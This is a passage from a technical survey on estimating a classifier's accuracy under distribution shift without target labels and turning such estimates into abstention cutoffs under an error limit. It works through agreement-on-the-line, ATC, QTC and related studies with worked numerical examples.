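| Probit | 0 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 1.28 | 1.64 | 2.33 |

Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.25, while going from 90% to 99% adds more than 1. The scale has no upper end, whereas a line drawn on plain percentages could run past 100%. On the probit scale, accuracy-on-the-line means that

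probit(target accuracy) = a × probit(source accuracy) + b

with the same slope a and intercept b for every model.

Miller and colleagues found an R² of 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2, a newer dataset made to resemble it. For 162 models tested on satellite images from later years, the R² was 0.984. The models included older methods, such as nearest neighbors and random forests, and modern neural networks. Training a model for longer, changing its size or giving it as little as 1% of the training data moved it along the line but not off it.

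A simplified setting shows how such a line can arise. Suppose the inputs in each of two categories form a round cloud in a space with many dimensions, and a classifier separates the clouds with a flat boundary. The probit of its accuracy is the distance from the boundary to the center of a cloud, divided by the cloud's width. If the distance between the centers is α times as large in the target domain and the width is γ times as large, every classifier's probit changes by the factor α ÷ γ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier that is 95% accurate on the source has a target probit of 0.7 × 1.645 = 1.15, or an accuracy of 87.5%. If the shift also moves the centers in a random direction, the result hardly changes, because with so many dimensions that direction is nearly parallel to any given boundary.

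The argument fails if the clouds change shape as well as size. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 photographs. R² was 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in every direction, and 0.93 when it had the same pattern of variation as the photographs. The argument also assumes that the push is unrelated to the models, which may not be true if some of them were trained on extra data that resembles the target domain.

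### The same line for agreement

Fitting the accuracy line requires target labels, which aren't available in this setting. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to fit it without them. They measured agreement, the share of inputs on which two neural networks give the same answer, in both the source and target domains. Whenever the networks' accuracies fell on a straight line on the probit scale, their agreements did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

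They tested 50 models on ImageNetV2, a re-creation of ImageNet, and at least 150 on each of seven other shifts. The last two columns below apply their fitted lines to a model with 80% source accuracy.

| Target domain | Slope, accuracy | R², accuracy | Slope, agreement | R², agreement | Target accuracy by accuracy line | Target accuracy by agreement line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.999 | 0.857 | 0.997 | 68.9% | 69.7% |
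| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.999 | 0.839 | 0.996 | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | 0.997 | 0.972 | 0.993 | 68.7% | 70.7% |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834 | 0.995 | 0.870 | 0.996 | 68.2% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.762 | 0.974 | 0.766 | 0.974 | 63.8% | 64.8% |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 0.952 | 0.998 | 0.954 | 0.995 | 73.8% | 75.2% |
| Tumor slides (Camelyon17) | 0.373 | 0.263 | 0.381 | 0.226 | 64.1% | 65.4% |
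| Wild animals (iWildCam) | 0.700 | 0.738 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 71.0% | 59.9% |

The agreement line gives the higher figure in all six rows with a good fit. The difference is about one or two points in most rows, but more than four on CIFAR-10.2, where Baek and colleagues found that the slopes differed by more than chance would explain. Overestimating accuracy is more dangerous than underestimating it for someone setting a cutoff.

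### From agreement to an accuracy estimate

Baek and colleagues offer two algorithms. The simpler one, ALine-S, works like this:

1. Run every model in the collection on the labeled source data and on the unlabeled target inputs.
2. For each pair of models, compute the probit of their agreement in each domain.
3. Fit a straight line through these points, which gives the slope a and the intercept b.
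4. Take the probit of the source accuracy of the model of interest, multiply it by a, add b, and convert the result back to a percentage.

Suppose networks A, B and C are 90%, 85% and 80% accurate on the source and agree at the following rates, with probits in brackets.

| Pair | Source agreement | Target agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 88% (1.175) | 77% (0.739) |
| A and C | 82% (0.915) | 70% (0.524) |
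| B and C | 80% (0.842) | 66% (0.412) |

The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.939 and an intercept of −0.359. The probit of A's source accuracy is 1.282, so A's predicted target probit is 0.939 × 1.282 − 0.359 = 0.844, which corresponds to an accuracy of 80.1%. The same steps give 73.0% for B and 66.7% for C.

ALine-S uses the target agreements only to fit the line, and then ignores how a particular model behaved on the target. The other algorithm, ALine-D, puts that information back. If accuracy and agreement lie on the same line, then for any two models

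average probit of target accuracy = probit(target agreement) + a × (average probit of source accuracy − probit(source agreement))

Subtracting the agreement equation from the accuracy equation cancels the intercept and leaves the plain disagreement method with a correction. The bracket is the gap between accuracy and agreement on the source, where labels exist, and the slope converts that gap to the target.

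For A and C, the average probit of source accuracy is 1.062 and the probit of their source agreement is 0.915, so the gap is 0.147. The right-hand side is 0.524 + 0.939 × 0.147 = 0.662, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 75%. Using plain agreement as the estimate would give 70%. The right-hand side is 0.724 for A and B and 0.504 for B and C. Solving the three equations together gives estimated target accuracies of 81.1% for A, 71.4% for B and 67.1% for C.

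ALine-D's accuracy estimate is a point higher than ALine-S's for A and more than a point lower for B, because A and C agree on the target slightly more often than the line predicts, while B and C agree slightly less often. ALine-D needs at least three models, since two models give only one equation for two unknown accuracies. A collection of 150 models has 11,175 pairs, which give far more equations than unknowns, so ALine-D finds the accuracies that come closest to satisfying all of them.

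### How accurate the estimates were

Baek and colleagues compared both algorithms with average confidence, ATC and plain agreement between two models. The table gives the MAE, averaged over the models in each collection.

| Target domain | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | Average confidence | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 4.51 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 8.23 | 5.42 |
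| ImageNetV2 | 2.06 | 2.08 | 1.14 | 66.2 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.45 | 1.75 | 1.78 | 4.47 | 3.47 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 1.32 | 1.97 | 1.31 | 5.94 | 2.57 |
| CIFAR-10 with changed color saturation | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 2.03 | 4.14 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 2.89 | 8.99 |
| Cell images (RxRx1) | 0.27 | 0.52 | 2.97 | 2.46 | 8.69 |
| Tumor slides (Camelyon17) | 5.47 | 8.31 | 11.93 | 13.30 | 6.79 |
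| Wild animals (iWildCam) | 4.95 | 6.01 | 12.12 | 4.46 | 7.35 |

The error of 66.2 for average confidence on ImageNetV2 is hard to believe. Garg and colleagues found an error of about 6 on similar data, so a misplaced decimal point is a likely explanation.

ALine-D beat ATC on eight of the ten shifts, but on most of those where the linear trend holds, the difference was under half a point. Its advantage is clearer for models that do badly on the target. ATC's estimates get less accurate for these models, while ALine-D's were about equally accurate for good and bad models. The comparison slightly favors the confidence-based methods, because Baek and colleagues reported the better of each method's results with and without temperature scaling, and picking the better one requires target labels.

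The correction to plain agreement matters much more. On the cell images, it cut the error from 8.69 points to 0.27.

Baek and colleagues describe the error as at most two points where agreement-on-the-line holds, but their CIFAR-10.2 result is nearly four. The accuracy and agreement lines there are both almost perfectly straight, but they don't coincide, so a high R² for agreement is only a partial check on the estimate. These errors are also averages over many models, and the error for any one model could be larger.

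A later comparison by other researchers, *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), is broadly favorable to the agreement method. It applied ten estimators to 29 target datasets using 1,444 models and measured how well each estimator ranked the models by true accuracy, on a scale from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one. The agreement method scored 0.996 on ImageNetV2 and 0.991 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. It scored above 0.7 on 20 datasets, more than any other method, with ATC next at 19. But a method can rank models perfectly while overstating every accuracy by ten points, so these scores are little evidence that the estimates are close enough to set a cutoff.

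### Two datasets where the line fails

Camelyon17 contains tissue images from several hospitals, and the model classifies whether each one shows a tumor. The target is a hospital missing from the training data, which stains and photographs tissue differently. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% source accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on the new hospital. Neither averaging ten training runs of each model nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the scatter. Strongly altering the training images, for instance with random distortions, reduced it a good deal.

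In the tests by Baek and colleagues on Camelyon17, R² was 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement, so no fitted line describes these models well. ALine-D still had the lowest error of any method, at 5.47 points. A worse problem is that the agreement method tended to rank better models below worse ones, with a ranking score of −0.637.

iWildCam contains photographs from automatic cameras in the wild, and the target images come from cameras in new places. R² was 0.74 for accuracy and 0.42 for agreement, and the slopes were far apart, at 0.700 and 0.411. The agreement line is therefore too pessimistic for accurate models, by about 11 points at a source accuracy of 80%. ALine-D corrected some of this and had an MAE of 4.95, but average confidence did better at 4.46. Baek and colleagues write that ALine-D surpasses earlier methods even where the line fails, which isn't true here.

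Miller and colleagues had already found that, on this dataset, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on the animal photographs, with R² values of 0.88 and 0.54. They suggest that ImageNet shows objects from more angles than the wildlife cameras do, which may help with new camera positions. On the satellite images, which all look straight down, pretrained models stayed on the same line as the others. Estimates from a collection that mixes the two kinds of model can therefore be accurate on one target and poor on another.

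### Why neural networks, and how many

Accuracy-on-the-line holds for many kinds of model, but Baek and colleagues found that only neural networks have a matching agreement line. On foggy CIFAR-10 images, the accuracies of random forests, nearest neighbors, linear models and other families lay on the same line as those of the networks. Agreement within some of these families was also linear, but its slope and intercept did not match those of the accuracy line, so ALine-S would give an estimate that looks precise but is wrong.

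Nobody has fully explained why agreement-on-the-line holds. The generalization disagreement equality covers only copies of a single design, but agreement-on-the-line also holds between different designs, whose agreement often differs from their accuracy. High accuracy doesn't explain it either. If one model in a pair were perfect, the pair's agreement would equal the other model's accuracy, so the agreement and accuracy lines would match, but pairs of weak networks also fall on the line.

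The method needs a collection of models, which could take a lot of compute to train. Baek and colleagues propose using checkpoints as the collection, which are copies of a single network saved at different stages of its training. They saved a CIFAR-10 network every five passes through the data and an ImageNet network after every pass. The agreements between checkpoints still gave a line close to the accuracy line. With checkpoints, ALine-D's error was 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2, compared with 1.11 and 2.06 for collections of separately trained models. The larger error is reasonable for a developer who would otherwise have to train dozens of networks.

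Where agreement-on-the-line holds, fewer than 15 models were often enough, and adding more didn't always reduce the error. But the method requires either checkpoints or other models trained for the same task, plus labeled source data to measure their accuracy. Baek and colleagues found a similar pattern in reading comprehension, but nearly all their evidence comes from images.

### A case that mathematics can settle

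Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, worked out when the line appears in a simplified network. The network's first layer is random and fixed, so training only fits a linear model to that layer's outputs. The network predicts a number, and disagreement is the average squared difference between two networks' predictions. The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution whose covariance differs between the source and target domains. The results describe the limit in which the number of training examples, the input dimension and the network's width all grow in proportion.

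| Setting | Line for disagreement |
|---|---|
| Network wider than the number of training examples, no penalty on large weights | Exact |
| The same, with a penalty on large weights | Approximate |
| Network narrower than the number of training examples | None |
| Two networks with the same random first layer and separate training data | None |

So the line doesn't always exist, even in this simple case. Where it does, it has the same slope as the line for prediction error, as Baek and colleagues saw in real networks, but the intercept can differ. Both ALine algorithms assume the intercepts match. The small gaps between the accuracy and agreement lines in the table of slopes could have a similar cause, though a result about predicting numbers doesn't carry over directly to choosing categories.

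Lee and colleagues also trained these simplified networks on real images. Disagreement stayed on a line for corrupted CIFAR-10 images, corrupted small ImageNet images and Camelyon17, but prediction error didn't show a clear line on the last two. Lee and colleagues attribute this to concept shift, which changes the error but can't change disagreement, because disagreement doesn't depend on labels.

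This conflicts with Baek and colleagues' observation that the accuracy and agreement lines appear and disappear together. On Camelyon17, they found scattered agreement, whereas Lee and colleagues found a straight line for disagreement. One likely reason is that Baek and colleagues used a large mixture of network designs, while Lee and colleagues varied only the width of one simple design. If so, a straight agreement line is weaker evidence that accuracy is also on a line when it comes from a narrow family of models than when it comes from a varied mixture.

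### When the relation is a curve

Source and target accuracy can also have a precise relation that follows a curve. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) studied domains in which a majority group made up 90% of the source data and half of the target data, and a minority group made up the rest. They trained 500 models on each of six datasets and plotted each model's accuracy on the two groups.

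On three of the datasets, the training data contained a misleading shortcut, like the background in the cow and camel example. In one, most cats were indoors and most dogs were outdoors. The 500 models fell on a clear curve, which Liang and colleagues call a "moon shape". Along part of it, models that did better on the majority did worse on the minority. Suppose, for example, that one model relies on the animal's shape and another on the background:

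| | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies more on shape | 85% | 60% | 82.5% | 72.5% |
| Relies more on background | 95% | 30% | 88.5% | 62.5% |

The model that is six points more accurate on the source is ten points less accurate on the target. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that noisy training data and irrelevant features can reverse the usual relation, so that models with higher source accuracy tend to have lower target accuracy.

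Liang and colleagues tested whether the shortcut caused the curve. They kept the number of training images at 10,000 and the sizes of the two groups fixed, and changed only how strongly group correlated with label. A stronger correlation made the relation more curved. The curve also appeared with three training methods designed for shifts between groups. The other three datasets had a rare minority group but no shortcut, and there the probit scale turned a slight curve into a straight line.

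The shortcut also raises agreement above accuracy. Models that learned to recognize cats by their living rooms will all call an outdoor cat a dog, so they agree on a wrong answer. In the three datasets with a shortcut, agreement followed a separate curve above the accuracy curve, so an estimate based on agreement would be too high. Agreement and accuracy matched almost perfectly in the three datasets without a shortcut.

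Yu and colleagues saw the same weakness across methods. Their benchmark includes three datasets in which the target is the group most harmed by a shortcut the model learns, such as blond men when most blond people in the data are women. On these datasets, the agreement method's ranking scores were 0.473, 0.162 and −0.530, and ATC's were 0.219, 0.392 and 0.052. Many models confidently label blond men "not blond", which misleads both methods that use confidence and methods that compare models' answers.

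## How is an accuracy estimate turned into a cutoff?

Most of the estimators described so far predict accuracy over all the inputs in a new domain. That estimate is enough to set the cutoff only when the predicted error is within the limit, because then the model can answer everything. Otherwise the user needs the error rate among the answers that score above each possible cutoff.

To see what each method does, suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and its score is the probability it gives to its chosen answer, so scores run from 0.5 to 1. Each domain has 1,000 answers, and the scores are spread evenly within each band.

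| Score band | Source answers | Wrong | Source error | Target answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 500 | 10 | 2% | 300 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 45 | 15% | 300 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 95 | 47.5% | 400 |

With an error limit of 10%, the cutoff for the source domain is 0.633. It accepts the top two bands and a third of the bottom one, a total of 867 answers, 87 of them wrong. The target domain has more low scores. If each score has the same chance of error as in the source domain, the old cutoff accepts 733 target answers, of which 114 (15.6%) are wrong.

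### Why the ATC threshold can't be the cutoff

ATC sets its threshold so that the share of source answers scoring below it equals the source error rate. Here 150 source answers are wrong, and the lowest 150 scores fill three quarters of the bottom band, so the ATC threshold is 0.65. On the target, 400 × 0.75 = 300 answers score below 0.65, so the predicted overall error is 30%.

The same count can't reliably estimate the error rate among accepted answers, because Garg and colleagues count every answer above the threshold as right. The predicted error rate is therefore zero at any cutoff of 0.65 or higher. However, 9.3% of the source answers above 0.65 are wrong, and 14.1% of the target answers above 0.65 would be wrong if the error rate at each score stayed the same.

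Cutoffs below 0.65 are no better, because ATC counts only the accepted answers between the cutoff and 0.65 as wrong. With a 10% error limit, ATC would allow a cutoff of 0.611. This is lower than the source cutoff even though the target is harder, and 17.4% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

Using ATC's threshold as the cutoff withholds about 79 correct source answers that ATC counts as wrong and keeps the 79 wrong ones that it counts as correct. These mistakes cancel in the accuracy estimate, but not when the threshold decides which answers to withhold.

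### Refitting ATC at each cutoff

The obvious repair is to run ATC on the accepted answers alone. This is a derivation from the published method, and nobody seems to have published it as a way of choosing cutoffs. For each candidate cutoff t:

1. Keep the source answers with scores of at least t, and count the wrong ones.
2. Find the level q above t such that the number of kept source answers between t and q equals the number of wrong ones.
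3. Divide the number of target answers between t and q by the number of target answers at or above t. The result is the predicted accepted error.

The lowest cutoff whose prediction stays within the limit is the new cutoff, before any allowance for sampling error.

At a cutoff of t = 0.7, the model accepts 800 source answers, 55 of them wrong. The 55 lowest-scoring accepted source answers have scores between 0.7 and 0.737. On the target, 55 of the 600 accepted answers have scores in that range, so their predicted error rate is 55/600, or 9.2%. The lowest cutoff that meets the error limit is 0.696, which gives 60.8% coverage.

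In the cow and camel model from Garg and colleagues, this refit is exact at every cutoff, for the same reason that ATC's overall estimate is exact. When 60% of the animals are on the unusual background and the cutoff withholds answers for totals within 0.5 of zero, the predicted and true values are both 8.8%.

When that model doesn't hold, the refit depends heavily on how many scores lie just above the cutoff. If the 300 target answers in the middle band all scored between 0.75 and 0.9, none would lie between 0.7 and 0.737, so the predicted error rate among answers accepted at 0.7 would be zero. But 45 of those 300 answers would still be wrong if the band's error rate held.

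The closest published method comes from medical imaging. *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto et al., 2025) fits separate ATC levels to a classifier's positive and negative answers, to monitor the classifier's performance rather than to pick an abstention cutoff.

### Reweighting by score

A simpler derivation applies importance weighting to the scores themselves. It takes the error rate of each score band from the source and the number of answers in each band from the target:

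predicted accepted error(t) = sum over bands of (target answers in the band above t × source error in the band) ÷ (all target answers above t)

At a cutoff of 0.7, the estimated error rate is (300 × 2% + 300 × 15%) ÷ 600 = 8.5%. Lowering the cutoff to 0.688 accepts some of the bottom band, which raises the estimated error rate to exactly 10% and coverage to 62.4%. The table compares the predictions on the target domain.

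| Cutoff | Coverage | ATC's own count | Refitted ATC | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30% | 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 0% | 7.2% | 6.3% |
| 0.7 | 60% | 0% | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| 0.688 | 62.4% | 0% | 11.7% | 10.0% |
| 0.65 | 70% | 0% | 18.4% | 14.1% |
| 0.633 | 73.3% | 4.5% | 20.9% | 15.6% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 24.1% |

Refitted ATC is more pessimistic than reweighting here because the target has extra scores in the bottom band. The refit counts most of the extra answers just above the cutoff as errors, while reweighting counts only 47.5% of them as errors.

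Reweighting is correct if a given score has the same chance of error in both domains. This is a stronger assumption than covariate shift. The earlier income example violates it, and it also failed badly in the reading-comprehension tests by Kamath and colleagues. Replacing the source error rates with the corrected ones that Białek and colleagues estimate would fix the income example, but it requires weights for the inputs and not only for the scores.

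Another approach is to accept only answers whose confidence scores are reliable. If the accepted answers are calibrated on the target domain, their error rate is one minus their average score. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) trains a separate network to choose which inputs to accept, using artificially altered copies of the source data to prepare it for distribution shift. Calibration error among the accepted predictions was only 18% to 25% lower than with the usual confidence-based rules, and the method isn't designed to meet an error limit.

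### An error that no score shows

Suppose that 10% of the target answers in the top band are wrong, up from 2%, and nothing else changes. The cutoff of 0.688 then accepts 624 answers, of which 86 are wrong, so accepted error is 13.8%. The target scores are unchanged, so refitted ATC and reweighting give the same predictions and cutoffs as before.

The change adds 24 errors per 1,000 inputs, all among the accepted answers. Overall error rises from 24.1% to 26.5%, a difference of 2.4 points, and an estimator that misses by that much on average would count as good in most of the comparisons above. At 62.4% coverage, however, the miss in accepted error is 2.4 ÷ 0.624 = 3.8 points. A small miss in overall accuracy can matter more when coverage is lower.

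### Disagreement among the accepted answers

A second model can add information that the first model's scores lack. The derivation is the same as before. We keep the inputs that the first model scores above the cutoff and measure how often the second model disagrees with the first on those inputs.

Suppose that at a cutoff of 0.7 the two models disagree on 40 of the 800 accepted source answers, or 5.0%, while the first model gets 6.9% wrong. On the target they disagree on 42 of 600 accepted answers, or 7.0%, so disagreement alone would predict an error of 7.0%. But disagreement underestimated the error on the source, so we might add the source gap of 1.9 points, which gives 8.9%, or multiply by the source ratio of 55 ÷ 40, which gives 9.6%. All three estimates are under the limit, and we can't tell from the source data which correction would be more accurate on the target. ALine-D makes a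 similar correction on the probit scale, but the evidence for it comes from agreement over all inputs. Whether agreement stays on a line among only the most confident answers is an open question.

With the 24 extra errors in the top band, the true accepted error is 12.5%, so the cutoff of 0.7 should fail. If the second model answers all 24 of those questions correctly, the models disagree on 66 of the 600 accepted answers, or 11.0%, and the cutoff does fail. If the second model makes the same 24 mistakes, disagreement stays at 7.0% and the cutoff passes.

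Disagreement among accepted answers exactly matches their error rate if the group of copies is calibrated on the new domain and the cutoff is based on how many copies agree. In that case, the match found by Jiang and colleagues holds at every level of agreement, so it also holds for the answers above the cutoff. In the spam filter example, the developer might accept only the 900 emails on which at least 80% of the copies give the same answer. Two random copies then disagree on 10.7% of the accepted emails, and a random copy is wrong on 10.7% of them.

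### Quantile Thresholded Confidence

The closest published method to a label-free cutoff solves a related problem, in which a classifier returns a set of labels, such as "cat or fox", instead of abstaining. The set is large when the model is unsure. A conformal predictor uses labeled data to choose how large the sets must be to contain the right label at least, say, 90% of the time. Researchers call that share "coverage", but "hit rate" is clearer because "coverage" also means the share of inputs a model answers.

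The hit rate drops on a new domain for the same reasons that accepted error rises. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples*, calibrated three kinds of conformal predictor on ImageNet for a hit rate of 0.9 and tested them on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of the same objects. The hit rate was 0.64 for one and 0.38 for the other two, which produce smaller sets. The predictor that did best on the sketches had a hit rate of 0.68 on a dataset whose target domain contains different breeds of the same animals.

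Their correction, Quantile Thresholded Confidence (QTC), changes the goal on the source. A 10% miss rate on the target might correspond to a 5% miss rate on the source. If so, calibrating on the source labels for 5% gives the right sets for the target. QTC estimates this source miss rate, β, from the scores in two ways:

- Find the score that 10% of target answers fall below. β is the share of source answers below that score.
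- Find the score that 10% of source answers lie above. β is the share of target answers above that score.

In the three-band example, 10% of target scores are below 0.55, and so are 5% of source scores. The highest 10% of source scores are above 0.98, and so are 6% of target scores. This gives two estimates of β, 5% and 6%, and QTC takes the smaller. Yilmaz and Heckel use both estimates because either can fail. For example, networks tend to be overconfident, and the estimate based on low scores can be inaccurate when few scores are low.

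They also prove that QTC works in the cow and camel model. Suppose the goal is a 3% miss rate, and the share of animals on the unusual background rises from 20% in the source to 60% in the target. Without a correction, sets calibrated to miss 3% of source animals miss 9% of target animals. The lowest 3% of target scores belong to animals with totals within 0.1 of zero. Only 1% of source animals have totals that close to zero, so β is 1%, and sets calibrated to miss 1% of source animals miss exactly 3% of target animals.

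The theorem covers only the estimate based on low scores, and only miss rates below the model's source error rate. It also describes what happens with unlimited data. For n examples in each domain, the estimate of β is off by at most

√(2 ln(16/δ) ÷ (n × u × s²))

with probability at least 1 − δ, where s and u are the shares of animals on the unusual background in the source and the target. With n = 10,000 and δ = 10%, that allows an error of about 21 points. Bringing it down to one point would take more than four million examples in each domain, although the method may do much better in practice than the bound suggests.

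Yilmaz and Heckel report that QTC nearly closed the gap for one conformal predictor across several natural shifts of ImageNet, though they plot the corrected hit rates rather than listing them. QTC did much better than regressions that learn the right threshold from 90 artificially corrupted versions of ImageNet. They also compared it with importance weighting on a collection of six image styles, with infographics as the target. Weighting did better when labeled images from all six styles were available, including infographics, but QTC was slightly better when only photographs had labels.

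QTC targets the miss rate, not accepted error. With two categories, a set that holds both labels amounts to an abstention, and a set misses when it holds only the wrong label. The miss rate is therefore the share of all inputs that get a wrong answer, while accepted error is the share of answered inputs that do. In the three-band example, a perfect correction to a 10% miss rate would put the threshold at 0.648. The model would then answer 703 of the 1,000 target inputs and get 100 wrong, so its accepted error would be 14.2%.

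QTC's own estimate of 5% gives a threshold of 0.722 and a miss rate of 4.6%, far below the 10% goal. Accepted error is 8.1%, which is under 10% only because QTC overcorrected. With a thousand categories, the miss rate and accepted error differ more, because a set of ten labels can contain the right one even when the model's top choice is wrong.

Yilmaz and Heckel say that their method can't guarantee reliability in general, and that predicting accuracy alone "doesn't provide a solution for recalibration". *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) takes a similar position on label sets that must be reliable for every class, even when unlimited unlabeled target data is available.

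### Sampling margins

The predictions in the three-band example treat each source error rate as exact, but 45 wrong answers out of 300 could easily have been 38 or 52. At a cutoff of 0.7, the reweighted prediction of 8.5% has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The limited number of target scores contributes a separate error of only about 0.3 points, which hardly changes the total, so more unlabeled data would barely help. By a rough calculation, refitted ATC has a standard error of about 2 points at the same cutoff, because its level also varies from sample to sample.

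Coverage, the share of inputs the model answers, is easier to estimate than accuracy because it requires no labels. *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (2024) uses unlabeled target data to set a cutoff for a chosen coverage, with a margin of √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n) for n inputs. With 1,000 target inputs and δ = 10%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points in either direction.

To limit error among accepted answers, the user can add a margin for chance to the error predicted at each cutoff and keep only the cutoffs where the total is below 10%. In the table, the predictions come from reweighting and the margins from a normal approximation, which adds 1.28 standard errors for a 10% chance of failure and 2.33 for a 1% chance.

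| Cutoff | Coverage | Predicted error | Upper limit, 10% chance of failure | Upper limit, 1% chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 45% | 6.3% | 7.7% | 8.8% |
| 0.75 | 52.5% | 7.6% | 9.0% | 10.1% |
| 0.70 | 60% | 8.5% | 9.9% | 11.0% |
| 0.65 | 70% | 14.1% | 15.8% | 17.3% |

Searching over many cutoffs raises the same problem as it does with labels. Suppose the candidates are the ten cutoffs from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. *SIFT* (2026), which studies a detector that checks a model's written reasoning, divides the allowed chance of failure among the candidates. If the total is 10%, each cutoff gets 1%, and the lowest that passes is 0.80. Starting from 0.95 and stopping at the first cutoff that fails allows the full 10% for each test and reaches 0.70, although 0.70 passes so narrowly that a more exact calculation could reject it. In this example, the second search gives 15 percentage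 points more coverage.

Neither margin protects against a wrong assumption. A cautious user might require a predicted error of 6% in case the estimate is four points too low, which raises the reweighted cutoff to 0.811 and lowers coverage to 43%. If the top band's error is really 10%, accepted error is still 11.5%. The stricter requirement greatly reduces coverage in this case but helps little, because a higher cutoff concentrates the accepted answers in the band where the estimate is wrong.

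### Published tests

No published study appears to have used ATC, disagreement or agreement-on-the-line to choose a cutoff and then checked with target labels whether the error rate on accepted answers stayed within the limit. Researchers studying abstention under shift tend to have other goals. For example, in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) look for confidence scores that separate right from wrong answers well on shifted data, not for a cutoff that meets an error limit.

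*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) uses labeled examples and a batch of unlabeled inputs to decide when to answer, without scanning a list of cutoffs. For each new input, it computes a number E such that E multiplied by the unknown loss (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one) averages at most one. If the system answers only when E is at least 1/α, the loss from each answer is at most α × E × loss, so the overall chance of releasing a wrong answer is at most α. A second version compares E values across the batch to control accepted error on average over many batches, so accepted error in a single batch can still exceed the limit. Both versions assume that the labeled and unlabeled data come from the same distribution, but an extension uses importance weighting to handle covariate shift.

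The most direct test is in *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026). The method requires error on accepted answers to stay below a limit and coverage to stay above a minimum, since a system could meet any error limit by answering almost nothing. It assumes covariate shift, with weights that are constant within each of a fixed set of input groups. It estimates the weights and tests the cutoffs on separate parts of the data. A cutoff passes only if its weighted error, plus margins for sampling and for mistakes in the weights, is under the limit and its coverage on unlabeled target data is high enough. If no cutoff passes, the method doesn't return one.

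They ran a simulated audit with 1,024 settings:

| Method | Settings where it approved a cutoff or clearly broke the requirements |
|---|---|
| Exact weights, with margins | Approved in 583, no violations |
| Estimated weights, with margins | Approved in 8, no violations |
| Estimated weights, no margin for their errors | Clear violations in 662 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | Clear violations in 40 |

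Without a margin for weight errors, the method failed badly, and with one, it refused to give a cutoff almost every time. The gap between 583 and 8 comes from having to estimate the weights, in settings where the assumptions hold by design. The only test on real data, from SQuAD to NewsQA (questions about news articles), ended in a refusal, so it provides no evidence that an approved cutoff would have held on the target.

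Liu and colleagues also prove that the assumption about groups can't simply be dropped. If the user knows only that covariate shift holds and that no weight exceeds some maximum, no valid method can reliably approve a cutoff in every case where a good one exists, however much data it has. In a further simulation, they let the weights vary within a group so that the inputs the model gets wrong became more common. This caused true violations that the method couldn't detect. In the worked example, the top band's error rate could rise from 2% to 10% in the same way if the harder questions with high scores became more common.

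### When no cutoff qualifies

If no cutoff passes, the safe default is to withhold every answer. *LEC* (2025), a method for setting cutoffs with labeled data, does this. In the three-band example, falling back on the source cutoff would be the worst choice, because 15.6% of accepted answers would be wrong even if each score still corresponded to the same accuracy as on the source domain.

The reason for the failure determines what to do next. Liu and colleagues separate a shortage of data from a limit that the model can't meet:

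- If some cutoffs have enough coverage but none passes the error test, more labeled source data may help.
- If no cutoff passes the coverage test, more unlabeled target data may help.
- If even the best cutoff can't meet both requirements, more data won't help. The user has to improve the model, raise the error limit or accept lower coverage.

The first diagnosis can be wrong, because errors in the weights can also make the error test fail, and the method doesn't always show which cause is responsible.

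In the three-band example, the highest coverage that meets a 10% error limit is 62.4%, assuming that error per score is unchanged. A user who needs to answer 70% of inputs would have to raise the limit to at least 14.1%. A user who needs to answer 60% can in principle keep the 10% limit, but with only 2.4 points of coverage to spare. The number of labeled source examples required grows steeply as this margin shrinks. Halving the margin roughly quadrupled the number in the main simulation by Liu and colleagues, and roughly tripled it or more in two others. This user may do better to accept 50% coverage than to collect enough labels for 60%.

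## What changes when the model is a language model answering questions?

Most of the methods so far assume a model that picks from a fixed list of categories, gives each choice one score, and was trained on a known set of examples. All three assumptions fail for a language model that writes its own answers. Before estimating its accuracy on a new domain, a user has to decide when two answers count as the same, which number to use as the confidence score, and which data to treat as the source domain.

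### When do two answers agree?

Two written answers can mean the same thing in different words, so someone has to choose a matching rule. Suppose one model answers "1969" and another answers "July 1969":

| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The two strings must be identical | No agreement |
| Word overlap (F1) | Partial credit for shared words | 0.67 |
| Mutual entailment | A second model checks whether each answer implies the other | No agreement, because "1969" doesn't imply July |

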